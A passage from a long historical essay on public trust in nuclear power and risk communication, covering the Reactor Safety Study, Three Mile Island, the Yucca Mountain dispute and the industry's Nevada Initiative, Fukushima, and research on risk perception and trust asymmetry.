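On 18 January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. It ordered its staff to stop using the study to compare reactors with other dangers unless they also stated how uncertain the figures were. It still supported the study's method and wanted its staff to use it more.

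News reports left out most of these distinctions. Science News ran the headline *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979), and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's television broadcast *Nuclear Reactors* reported that the government had admitted some of its reassurance was unfounded. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to a correspondent that it had not withdrawn support for the study as a whole. This was true, but in 1975 it had promoted the summary far more than the study, so the public had reason to think the summary was the study.

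### Three Mile Island

Less than ten weeks after the withdrawal, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted. The company that ran the plant at first played down the accident, and the state's lieutenant governor soon complained that it had given conflicting information. When the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, about 140,000 people left. But the containment held and little radioactivity escaped, and later studies have found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby.

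Supporters and critics of nuclear power could both claim that Three Mile Island had proved them right. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that each reactor had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year. American reactors of this kind had run for something like 400 years in total by then, so the estimate implied only about a 2% chance that a core would already have melted. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it made the estimate much harder to defend. However, the study had also predicted that most core melts would do little harm to the public, and this one did little.

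The study's technical volumes also held up better than its summary. They had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, and a combination of the two caused the accident. A later Nuclear Regulatory Commission booklet calls the study a "watershed event" for risk assessment. The comparisons with lightning and meteorites had drawn attention away from the part of the study most useful for preventing accidents.

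The accident also created an awkward duty for an industry used to reassuring people. Federal law requires the companies that run reactors to give their neighbours emergency information in advance, which means admitting that an accident could release radiation and require an evacuation. Companies that have spent years telling a town that nothing will go wrong must then persuade it to learn its evacuation route. *Speak no evil*, a dissertation on how companies provide this information, traces their difficulties to the themes of their earlier promotion.

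Wellock dates a third approach to the public, "earning trust", from 1979. The industry put less effort into education campaigns and more into running its plants well and complying with regulation. Its opponents had already turned to state and local governments, where they often blocked plants or forced a referendum. No American utility ordered a new reactor between 1978 and the early 1990s. Public opposition was only part of the reason. Orders had slowed before the Three Mile Island accident, and Wellock told the workshop that most cancelled or closed plants failed for economic reasons.

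### "Nuclear phobia"

Some of the industry's supporters thought the public's reaction was a psychiatric matter. Robert DuPont, a psychiatrist who treated phobias, watched recordings of television news about nuclear power and concluded that fear ran through the coverage. He said journalists covered reactors the way phobic people think, in a chain of "what if" questions, each worse than the last. The Media Institute, a Washington organisation that depended on donations from companies and foundations, published his analysis in 1980 as *Nuclear Phobia*.

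The institute's backers stood to gain from the diagnosis, which does not make it wrong, but it has other problems. Psychiatrists of the time diagnosed a phobia only if the patient recognised that the fear was excessive, and opponents of nuclear power did not think theirs was. Asking "what if" is not a sign of illness either. Rasmussen's team had spent three years asking what would happen if a pipe broke and then the cooling failed. The engineers also estimated how likely each step was, which a frightened person may not do, but by 1980 the regulator had disowned their overall risk estimate.

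Even so, many experts still thought the public was irrational. Slovic, Layman and Flynn (1991) collected examples about radioactive waste in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste*. Sir John Hill, who chaired Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, said he had never come across an industry where the public and insiders saw the problems so differently. The physicist Alvin Weinberg compared the fear of radiation to the fear of witches, and hoped that "rad-waste phobia" might fade if environmentalists called it unfounded. Harold Lewis, whose review group had criticised the Reactor Safety Study for overconfidence, wrote in 1990 that the risk from properly buried waste was "ridiculously low". His opinion is better evidence than that of someone the industry employed, because he had no record of going easy on it. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*,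 also quote his complaint that the technical problems were "embarrassingly easy" to solve and the political ones impossible.

By then, psychologists had found other explanations for the fear, including dread of catastrophes that people cannot control. Researchers used the dispute over where to bury nuclear waste to examine another explanation, that people distrusted those in charge.

### Yucca Mountain and the Department of Energy

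Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. In 1982 Congress made the Department of Energy responsible for burying it, and in 1987 it told the department to consider only one site, Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic rock about 100 miles from Las Vegas. Nevada had no nuclear power plants, but the federal government had tested nuclear weapons there. In 1989 the state made it illegal to store high-level radioactive waste in Nevada.

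The Department of Energy had a poor record of handling waste. It ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, where leaks had contaminated so much land that experts expected the cleanup to cost more than $150 billion. Around this time the public learned that a plant at Hanford, in Washington state, had released large amounts of radiation in the 1940s and 1950s.

In 1990 a board of the National Research Council criticised the Department of Energy for misleading the public by promising levels of safety that nobody could reach. But the board thought the uncertainties did not necessarily mean the risks were significant. An expert could therefore believe that the waste would be safe underground and still think the department had oversold its safety.

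Slovic and colleagues questioned 3,334 people by telephone in 1988 and 1989. They sampled the whole country and Nevada, as well as southern California and Phoenix, Arizona, where many visitors to Nevada come from. They first asked people what came to mind when they thought of an underground repository for nuclear waste, and collected exactly 10,000 answers. More than half fell into two categories, harmful consequences such as death and pollution, and negative ideas such as "bad" or "scary". The word "dangerous" came up 539 times and "safe" 37 times. Asked how close to such a site they would be willing to live, people gave a median of 200 miles, twice the distance for a chemical-waste landfill.

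Nationally, 68% disagreed that people could trust the department to disclose accidents or serious problems promptly and fully. In Nevada, 69% said they would vote against the repository and 14% would vote for it. How they would vote depended closely on whether they trusted the department to be open about problems:

| "The department can be trusted to disclose any problems" | People who answered | Would vote against the repository |
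|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 204 | 92% |
| Somewhat disagree | 118 | 86% |
| Neutral | 6 | 67% |
| Somewhat agree | 63 | 65% |
| Strongly agree | 21 | 33% |

The last row covers only 21 people, seven of whom would have voted against, so the true share could easily be anywhere from about 17% to 55%. The general pattern holds without that row, since opposition falls by more than 20 points between those who somewhat distrusted the department and those who somewhat trusted it.

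A single survey cannot show that a more trustworthy department would have won the vote. Distrust may have led to opposition, opposition may have led to distrust, or a third factor, such as growing up near the weapons tests or resenting Congress for choosing Nevada, may have produced both. Slovic and colleagues found that people's first thoughts about the repository predicted their vote about as well as trust did. Of those who rated their first thought very negative, 91% would have voted against the repository, compared with 39% of those who rated it very positive.

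In *Trust as a determinant of opposition to a high-level radioactive waste repository* (1992), Flynn, Burns and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the Nevada survey answers and reported that trust influenced perceived risk, which in turn influenced attitudes to the site. But a model of this kind assumes which way the influence runs. It can show that the answers are consistent with that assumption, and the same answers might also fit a model in which the influence runs the other way.

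Follow-up surveys in 1990 and 1991 didn't settle the question either. Opposition in Nevada rose to 80% by March 1991, and trust in the department fell over the same period. Nevadans also came to trust President Bush much more to "do what is right" about the repository. The interviews took place just after the Gulf War, when his approval ratings were at a record high, so the war apparently influenced their answers. Another reason for caution is that the researchers carried out the 1991 survey for the State of Nevada, which was fighting the site, according to *Yucca Mountain Socioeconomic Project*.

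### The Nevada Initiative

Nuclear companies wanted the Yucca Mountain repository because they had nowhere else to send their spent fuel. In 1991 their trade group, the American Nuclear Energy Council, launched the Nevada Initiative, a campaign to change Nevadans' minds. Three local political insiders designed it: Kent Oram, who advised the state's Democratic governor; Ed Allison, a veteran Republican operative; and Don Williams, a consultant who had worked for both parties. The fullest account is *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995), an article in a newsletter critical of the public relations industry.

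The proposal ran to 22 pages and asked for $8.7 million over three years. It used military language throughout. The planners had established a "political beachhead" in Nevada, and advertisements would give "air cover" to elected officials who wanted to discuss what the state might get in return for the site. *Nuclear Industry Discovers Solution to Waste Problem* (1991), published in Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, a newsletter that opposed the repository, printed long extracts. In one, the planners wrote that advertising would move hostile Nevadans "into the undecided camp, where they will be more receptive to factual information". They also planned to hire local reporters to put the industry's case to other journalists. Oram trained Department of Energy scientists to answer critics, which tied the industry's campaign to the agency that was supposed to be studying the site impartially.

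The planners thought fear was the obstacle and blamed it on "free press against nuclear". Their list of its causes included science fiction films, but most of the items were real events, such as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, leaks and other plant problems.

The advertisements began in the autumn of 1991, narrated by Ron Vitto, a popular former sportscaster. One showed a train ramming a truck at high speed to demonstrate that the truck's cask of nuclear waste would survive. In others, scientists from the department explained that the waste would not explode, and viewers heard that living near a nuclear plant would not cause cancer. These claims were reasonable, but none addressed whether the department would tell Nevadans if something went wrong, which most people in the surveys doubted.

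Many Nevadans also thought they had heard such reassurances before. Grace Bukowski, of the local group Citizen Alert, said the planners had forgotten that Nevada was "the above-ground testing state". Former governor Grant Sawyer, who chaired the state's Commission on Nuclear Projects, told reporters that no amount of money would make Nevadans believe lies, according to the Reno Gazette-Journal.

Three weeks into the campaign, pollsters working for the industry found that 72% of Nevadans had seen the advertisements. Of those, fewer than 15% said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, 32% said they had become less supportive, and almost half said they did not believe the advertisements. About 74% of those polled said they would vote against the site, almost the same share as before.

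Then a utility executive leaked the plan to the Safe Energy Communication Council, an activist group in Washington. The leaked papers included a confidential letter from Allen Keesler, the president of Florida Power, asking other utilities for money. Ed Davis, a vice president of the trade group, had told Sawyer's commission in televised testimony that the campaign existed strictly "to inform and educate the public". Newspapers and television stations reported his statement alongside the plan to pressure the state. Senator Richard Bryan demanded that the Energy Secretary explain the department's role in the plan, and Governor Bob Miller asked other governors whether it was proper to use electricity customers' money in this way.

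People also made fun of the campaign. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys invented "Ron Ditto", a sportscaster who gave up his good reputation for money. They later dressed up as a two-headed mutant called Yucca Mountain Man to advertise a car dealership. A restaurant promoted its salad bar by putting a tomato through the same tests as the waste casks, including one with a speeding train. The trade group stopped the advertisements.

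In *The Nevada initiative* (1993), Flynn, Slovic and Mertz gave three reasons for the failure. The managers had misunderstood what the dispute was about, their attempt at covert manipulation had come to light, and, above all, people did not trust them enough to believe them. These researchers were not neutral. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects' *A Mountain of Trouble* (2002), the state's case against the site, thanks Flynn for managing its studies. But the industry's own pollsters had already reported that the advertisements were not working.

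### What people's own accounts of the advertisements can show

The most quoted figures on trust come from *Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992), a telephone survey of 701 people in the Las Vegas area at the end of June 1992. About 65% had seen or heard the advertisements. Only 3.3% said the advertisements had increased their trust in the government's plans, while almost 41% said they trusted the plans less and 60% reported no change. These shares add up to about 104%, so at least one of them is wrong. A magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck 12 miles from Yucca Mountain during the survey, before most of the interviews, which could have made people's answers more negative about a campaign that had told them the site was safe.

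A bigger problem is that the surveys asked people to say what had changed their minds. Someone who has always opposed the repository may answer "less supportive" simply to show what they think of the advertisements. The industry's poll suggests that many did. Among people who had seen the advertisements, those who said "less supportive" outnumbered those who said "more" by at least 17 points, or about 12% of all Nevadans. If that many people had moved from support to opposition, little support would have remained, because only about 15% of Nevadans had favoured the repository. But in 1992 Mushkatel and Pijawka still found 16% in favour and 74% against in the Las Vegas area, much the same as in earlier years. WISE News Communique (1994), an anti-nuclear newsletter, reported a later survey in which almost 30% of Nevadans said the advertisements had made them less supportive and 10% said more,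 yet the 69% who opposed the site were about as many as before.

The surveys therefore give good evidence that the campaign, planned at $8.7 million, won over almost nobody and that many people resented it. They give only weak evidence that the advertisements created new opponents. Testing that would have required showing the advertisements to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves afterwards. Some people may also have become more determined without changing sides, which a yes-or-no vote would miss.

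Mushkatel and Pijawka also asked respondents about trust. If a neutral source told them the repository was riskier than they had thought, 56% said they would be likely to change their view, compared with 46% if the source told them it was less risky. For information from the Department of Energy, the figure was 33%, and 78% believed that the department understated the risks. When the survey asked how the department could restore trust, a quarter of the answers were that nothing would work. But 64% said that greater public access to the department's information and decisions would improve their trust at least somewhat. A majority did not regard their distrust as permanent, though they may have been wrong about how they would react.

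The Department of Energy lost trust because of the industry's tactics as well as its own. In 1991 the Energy Secretary set up a task force on how to strengthen public trust in the waste programme. After two years of meetings, it concluded that distrust of the department was "not irrational" and would last a long time. Witnesses had repeatedly brought up the industry's publicity and blamed the department for it. SourceWatch's *Nuclear rap* quotes a critic named Walton, who complained about bus tours, toy trains and a "nuclear boutique" near the largest shopping mall, all based on the deficit model.

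In 1993 the industry changed its message. Citizens Against Nuclear Waste in Nevada (1993), an opposition group, reported that lobbyists were now telling legislators that the repository was inevitable and that the state should bargain for benefits. In the 1992 survey, 71% of Las Vegas respondents already agreed that the government would build it whatever Nevada did, yet almost three-quarters opposed it.

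Nevadans remained suspicious of the department. The Las Vegas Sun's *DOE wants Yucca* (2000) reported on leaked documents showing that the department had worked with the industry on a report in favour of the site before finishing its study, although federal law barred it from taking sides. KNPR's *Risk and Trust* (2002), a Nevada radio programme, cited a poll in which 83% of Nevadans opposed the project and more than 40% strongly disagreed that the government had done honest research. Congress approved the site that year over the state's objection, but a later administration stopped the work, and the United States still has no permanent place for its spent fuel. The advertisements were not to blame for this, since Nevadans overwhelmingly opposed the site before the campaign began.

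### Fukushima and the "safety myth"

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. For decades the Japanese government and power companies had told towns near reactors that a severe accident would not happen. The Japanese call this belief *anzen shinwa*, or the "safety myth".

The myth that Japan's nuclear plants were completely safe made them less safe. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, admitted in 2012 that it had been slow to prepare for severe accidents partly because it feared that new precautions would alarm local people, who had been promised there was no danger, and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. In 2008 its staff had calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, far above what it was built to withstand, but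 the company put off acting on the result. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "man-made". The agency that regulated nuclear safety had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the United States had abandoned in 1975. Japan replaced the agency with an independent regulator in 2012.

M. V. Ramana, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, told the National Academies workshop that this kind of overconfidence leads to poor designs and lax practices. He added that governments tend to respond to an accident with more reassurance. Three months after Fukushima, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission said that a similar disaster could not happen there.

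Weart drew a different lesson at the same workshop. He counted no deaths from radiation at Fukushima, and cited an estimate that about 30,000 people had died early from air pollution because countries shut down reactors and burned more fossil fuel. Japan has since accepted that the accident caused one worker's lung cancer, and more than 2,000 people in the prefecture died from causes connected with the disaster and its long evacuation. By Weart's figures, the reaction to the accident killed far more people than the radiation, which supports the industry's old complaint that people overrate the danger of reactors. But TEPCO's admission shows that a company can make an accident more likely by insisting on this point.

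### Germany's exit and the recovery in the polls

Germany reacted more strongly than any other country outside Japan. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government had extended the working lives of the country's reactors. Within days of the Fukushima accident it ordered the oldest ones to shut down, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The decision also had earlier causes, including a strong anti-nuclear movement dating from the 1970s, fallout from Chernobyl in 1986, and a previous government's law to phase out nuclear power.

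In 1991 Slovic and colleagues illustrated how hard trust is to regain with an accountant caught stealing, whom 100 later honest acts would do little to redeem. Support for nuclear power has since recovered much better than this suggests. In Gallup's polls, 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010, three decades after Three Mile Island, and 57% still did in 2013, two years after Fukushima. Support fell to 44% by 2016 but was back to 61% by 2025. In Pew Research Center polls, support for building more plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025.

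The timing suggests that accidents are only part of the explanation. American support fell furthest some years after Fukushima, when natural gas was cheap, and rose again as people worried more about energy prices, climate change and the supply of electricity. These polls also measure support for nuclear power, not trust in those who run it. A person might accept a reactor because the alternatives look worse and still doubt that its owner would report a leak. Wellock thinks the best hope for regaining trust is a long period without a major accident, which is how airlines regained theirs, though he warned that one accident could undo it.

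Many Germans also came to doubt their country's decision to close its reactors. When the last three closed in April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought the decision was wrong. In Japan, the newspaper Asahi Shimbun first found a majority in favour of restarting reactors in February 2023, nearly twelve years after the meltdowns, by 51% to 42%.

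## How researchers changed their explanation of public concern, 1969 to the 2000s

Arguments about nuclear reactors prompted much of the early research on why people fear some hazards more than others. Chauncey Starr had run an aircraft company's reactor-building division before becoming dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. In 1969 he published an estimate in *Science* of how much safety the public required of a new technology. Over the next three decades, the psychologists and sociologists who took up his question came to think that people were judging the organisations in charge of a risk as well as its size.

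### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In *Social benefit versus technological risk*, Starr used accident statistics, rather than people's stated opinions, to infer how much risk the public accepted. He assumed that American society had already worked out, by trial and error, how many accidental deaths it would tolerate in return for a technology's benefits. He plotted the death rate from each activity against a dollar estimate of its value to the people who took part.

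In "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969), Chauncey Starr saw three patterns. People seemed to accept risks they chose, such as skiing, that were roughly 1,000 times as great as the risks others imposed on them. They seemed to judge how much other risk was tolerable by comparing it with the death rate from disease. And the acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people would accept a technology that was eight times as dangerous if it was worth twice as much.

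Starr described the work as exploratory, but other writers quoted the results almost as laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce his results from the same data. Part of Starr's evidence for the cube law was that miners' wages rose with their accident rates. But miners earn most of their wage for the work itself. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour as basic pay and counted only the rest as payment for danger, risk rose roughly in proportion to that payment. For the other voluntary activities, a power of 1.8 fitted better than a cube. For the involuntary ones, the best fit was about the sixth power, although it rested on only three data points.

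If the benefit doubles, the acceptable risk rises about 3.5 times with a power of 1.8 and 64 times with a power of 6. Curves with such different slopes cross, so no fixed ratio such as 1,000 can describe the gap between them. The inputs were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave about $100.

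Otway and Cohen still thought that choice and personal control affected which risks people accept. They also pointed out that accident records show how dangerous things were, but people act on how dangerous they believe things to be, which researchers could learn only by asking them.

### Lay people and experts rank 30 hazards

In the late 1970s a group of psychologists in Oregon, including Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring to handguns, by the risk of death. People gave the least risky item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so an item they considered twice as risky got 20.

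*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) compared how 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 30 students, 25 business club members and 15 professional risk assessors ranked the risks of 30 activities and technologies. The League members and the students both ranked nuclear power as the most dangerous, while the business club ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. The experts were more worried than the public about X-rays, which they ranked seventh and the League members 22nd.

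The panel had only fifteen experts, but their risk ratings matched the number of deaths each activity caused in a year so closely that the researchers concluded the experts took "risk" to mean annual deaths. The lay ratings matched annual deaths only moderately. Lay people's ignorance of how many people die from each activity may not fully explain the difference. In *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, Fischhoff (1995) recalled an early discovery that experts and lay people could agree on the deaths in an average year and still disagree about how risky a technology was.

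Much of the disagreement about nuclear power was over how many people would die in a disastrous year. When the researchers asked how much worse such a year would be than a normal one, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that implied more than 10,000 deaths, and for more than 25%, the figure was 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 early deaths and had a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in any year. That death toll left out later cancers, and the regulator had already stopped relying on the study's overall risk figure. Even so, the highest public estimates were probably too high, since most estimates of the eventual deaths from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to some tens of thousands.

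The researchers also asked people to rate each hazard on nine scales, such as how new it was and whether those exposed had chosen it. Many of the ratings were correlated. For example, people usually rated voluntary risks as well known and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that account for many correlated ratings, and found two. *Dread risk* covers hazards that feel frightening, kill many people at once and are usually fatal. *Unknown risk* covers hazards that are new, that do their harm after a delay, and that neither scientists nor the people exposed fully understand. People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale.

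Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted the risk ratings of the League members and students almost perfectly. None of the nine scales was related to the experts' ratings.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the survey in 2013 with 75 American adults who took part online. The order of the 30 hazards had barely changed, and dread had become more important. Four of the hazards show how the scales separate risks that people tolerate from risks that alarm them:

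| Hazard | Perceived risk | Involuntary (1–7) | Controllable (1–7) | Kills many at once (1–7) | Dreaded (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| X-rays | 20 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

People rated nuclear power as a greater risk than smoking, although smoking kills hundreds of thousands of Americans a year and reactor accidents have killed very few. Smoking seemed familiar and voluntary, which may help explain how tobacco companies kept their customers for so long.

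These results are averages that compare how the public sees different hazards, so they cannot explain why one person fears reactors more than their neighbour does. A high perceived risk also does not always lead people to demand change. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they thought greatest. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link in 2013, when respondents rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list but, on average, considered that level of risk about acceptable.

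The Oregon findings soon influenced official advice. In 1989, a guide published as an appendix to the National Research Council's report on risk communication called the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived. Lay people and experts did often disagree because they meant different things by "risk". But the guide's criticism goes too far if it means that nobody can be mistaken about how many people a product kills.

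### Hazard plus outrage

Peter Sandman, the Rutgers researcher who devised the broccoli thought experiment, turned this research into the formula "risk equals hazard plus outrage". "Hazard" was what most specialists call risk, and "outrage" was everything else that upsets people. *Responding to Community Outrage* (Sandman, 1993) lists 20 sources of outrage and discusses 12 at length. Several came straight from the surveys, such as dread and whether people chose the risk. Others concerned the organisation responsible, such as whether people could trust it and whether it responded to complaints. Managers had more control over these than over how exotic a chemical was.

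Sandman and three colleagues tested the idea in two experiments with invented news stories, reported in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993). Readers saw a greater risk when a story described a public meeting full of distrust than when the meeting was calm, although the information about the risk was the same. When Sandman posted the paper on his website in 2000, he wrote that the claim that outrage matters more than hazard rested on two decades of consulting and "a scant handful" of studies, most of which were in that paper.

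Industry took up the formula anyway. Sandman gave his talk about 200 times between 1987 and 1992, and Holmes reported how public relations firms used it. One consultant, Tom Buckmaster, repeated Sandman's analogy that pushing a blindfolded person down a snowy mountain with planks tied to their feet is murder, but if the person agrees to go, it is skiing. He described his job as getting people, with all the relevant information, "to go along of their own free will." Tom Preston, who worked with coal companies on waste disposal, thought local people would accept the waste more readily if they understood what they gained from the industry, though he refused clients who would not deal honestly with them. Holmes concluded that these practices returned to the old idea of public relations as manufacturing consent.

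Holmes meant this as a compliment to the profession, but it is also the main objection to the formula. A company can lower outrage by apologising and setting up an advisory panel without reducing its emissions. Sandman assumed that his readers had a small hazard and an angry public, and warned that the book would be almost no help in the opposite case. He also wrote that he lacked the expertise to judge whether a chemical was dangerous, so the client decided which case applied. A client who underestimated the hazard would be calming people who had good reason to be alarmed. Because Sandman kept nearly all his clients anonymous, outsiders cannot check how often this happened.

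In his defence, Sandman told companies that ignoring or misleading the public was a losing strategy. Some of his remedies could also make a plant safer, because neighbours who can read its monitoring data may notice a leak that managers would rather overlook. But this only works if the company gives up some real control.

### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Sandman thought that when experts and the public disagreed about the size of a risk, the experts were more likely to be right. But experts were confident and wrong about the effects of Chernobyl in Cumbria, a hilly part of north-west England. In May 1986, heavy rain deposited radioactive caesium from the accident on the fells. In June, the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the area, and officials told farmers the ban would last about three weeks.

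Scientists had based the forecast on lowland clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot take it up. The acid, peaty soils of the fells do not bind it well, so the caesium stayed in the grass and the sheep kept eating it. The government extended the ban indefinitely. It lifted the last restrictions on British sheep farms in 2012.

Brian Wynne, who named the deficit model, interviewed the farmers. They told him that officials had ignored what they knew about their land and animals. Advisers suggested keeping the sheep in the valleys, where contamination was lower, but valley grass was scarce and the farmers needed it for later in the year. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading a clay mineral on the ground would bind the caesium. The farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned in, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment for much the same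 reason.

The farmers also lived near Sellafield, a nuclear complex where a reactor fire had released radioactivity in 1957. Many suspected that some of the caesium had been there before Chernobyl. Officials at first assured them that it had come from Chernobyl, but later measurements indicated that about half came from older sources, including weapons tests and Sellafield.

The farmers had not worked out the soil chemistry either, and officials were right that the lambs were contaminated. Wynne's study also covers a single case and relies heavily on interviews. But it is hard to say these farmers distrusted science because they did not understand it. They had seen officials present a forecast as certain, get it wrong, and then give advice that hill farmers could not follow.

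### What communicators learned by trial and error

By the mid-1990s, practitioners had tried most of the obvious ways to talk to a worried public. Fischhoff set them out as stages, each of which begins with the hope that it will be enough:

| What communicators hoped would be enough | What Fischhoff thought went wrong |
|---|---|
| Getting the numbers right | Silence looks suspicious once the risk becomes an issue |
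| Telling people the numbers | Raw figures confuse people and make experts seem out of touch |
| Explaining the numbers | People used to confident experts may mistake honest uncertainty for evasion |
| Comparing the risk with others that people accept | People can reasonably reject a small risk that brings them no benefit |
| Showing people that it is a good deal | The same trade-off looks better or worse depending on the wording, which raises suspicions of manipulation |
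| Treating people well | A smooth manner can look like a substitute for substance |
| Making people partners | Contact may reveal problems that nobody outside had imagined |

Fischhoff offered this as a personal and speculative history. He thought communicators needed the skills of each stage for the next, so a company that invites its neighbours onto a committee still has to get its numbers right. He also thought each new industry with a risk problem was likely to start at the first stage.

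The Reactor Safety Study pointed to risks that people already accept when it compared reactor accidents with lightning and meteorites. By 1988 even industry's own advisers were warning against such comparisons. Sandman, Slovic and Vincent Covello wrote a manual for chemical plant managers that included a table of risk comparisons, with repeated warnings in capital letters that using it could severely damage the reader's credibility.

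Fischhoff also answered the worry about managing anger. He wrote that risk communication should not "paper over situations where people are getting a bad deal", and that its best result would be "fewer, but better conflicts".

### Trust asymmetry and its tests

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, made trust central to the explanation. He argued that conflicts over risk came from a democratic system that steadily destroys trust, not from public ignorance or irrationality. His main evidence was a study in which 103 students read 45 invented news items about a nuclear plant in their community and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's management. Bad news, such as officials covering up a problem, had much more effect than good news, such as a clean safety record. The only good news with a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens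 with the legal power to close the plant.

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry:

- Bad events are easy to notice, whereas safe operation consists of nothing happening.
- People give bad events more weight.
- People find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news.
- Distrust feeds itself, because people avoid those they distrust and put the worst construction on what they do.

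Research on how people judge character had found something similar, according to *Vulnerability or resilience* (2023). People need to see many good acts before they credit someone with a good trait, but they withdraw that credit after a few bad ones. This can be sensible, because neither a routine reassurance nor a day without an accident is much evidence of how well a plant is run.

But the students were predicting how they would react to events that had not happened. Like the Nevadans who told pollsters how the waste advertisements had affected their views, they may have been expressing an opinion they already held. Later researchers tested this possibility. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and the other about the food industry, in which the effect of news depended on whether it was good or bad and on how much people already trusted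 the industry.

Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, put similar questions about genetically modified food to 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but people also tended to interpret events to fit their existing views of the technology. This makes trust more durable than Slovic's account suggests. Supporters of a technology may discount bad news about it, and opponents may dismiss improvements that its managers think should count in their favour.

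The psychologist Michael Siegrist, who published a critical review of the research in 2021, has found that trust matters most when people know little about a hazard and have to rely on others. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, explains that he also distinguishes *social trust*, which rests on a judgment that an institution shares one's values, from *confidence*, which rests on its past performance. In the model Siegrist helped develop, social trust influences confidence, so a company that people think of as greedy might get little credit for a good safety record.

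### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had an opportunity to apply these lessons after December 1984, when a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Canadian chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association followed in 1988, largely to repair the industry's image. Members agreed to follow codes on pollution, safety and relations with their neighbours, and one of the programme's slogans was "Don't trust us, track us."

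Public relations professionals admired it. Buckmaster told Holmes that the average person wants to hear "hold me accountable" rather than "trust me", and cited Responsible Care as an example. Companies were holding open days and telling local people more about what their plants did.

In a study published in 2000, the business researchers Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the emissions that American factories had to report to the government to compare members of the programme with other chemical companies. After allowing for the factories' size and type of business, they found that members had started out dirtier than non-members and then improved more slowly. They found no evidence that joining had sped up the reductions.

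King and Lenox could not observe what members would have done without Responsible Care, and companies estimated their own emissions, but a large effect should still have shown up. They attributed the result to the lack of penalties. At the time, a company could join, use the name and do little, because no independent checks were required. The American association later required outside audits. During the 1990s, then, the programme offered much of what Sandman recommended without any measurable effect on the pollution that people were worried about.

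### When the public does get it wrong

Researchers who stressed trust did not show that people judge risks accurately. In *Risk within reason*, an article in Science, Zeckhauser and Viscusi pointed out that people have great difficulty telling very small probabilities apart, and that even scientists may not appreciate the difference between a risk of 1 in 10 million and one of 1 in 100,000. In a country of 250 million people, the first would kill 25 people a year and the second 2,500. One such mistake does little harm, but Zeckhauser and Viscusi noted that small risks add up to a large part of the danger people face. If a government spends its money on the smaller risk because it sounds more frightening, more people will die.

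People also often underestimate risks. Sandman thought most people are apathetic about most risks and very hard to alarm, even about serious ones such as radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Many smokers believed that filtered and low-tar cigarettes were safer. Correcting that belief would have done far more good than calming any exaggerated fear of reactors, but the companies in a position to correct it made money from selling those cigarettes.

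Information helps most when people have a decision to make. Fischhoff described a study of neck artery surgery in which the researcher calculated how each possible side effect would change a rational patient's choice. Only a few of the many side effects made a practical difference, so doctors should make sure that patients understand those few. Fischhoff's own group mapped what scientists knew about a hazard, interviewed people to find out what they believed, and then wrote material to fill the gaps.

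Information about risk can help a patient decide whether to have an operation, or a homeowner decide whether to buy a radon test kit, but it does not by itself give the neighbours of a planned waste site a say in whether it gets built.

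## Genetically modified food: being right about safety and losing the argument, 1996 to today

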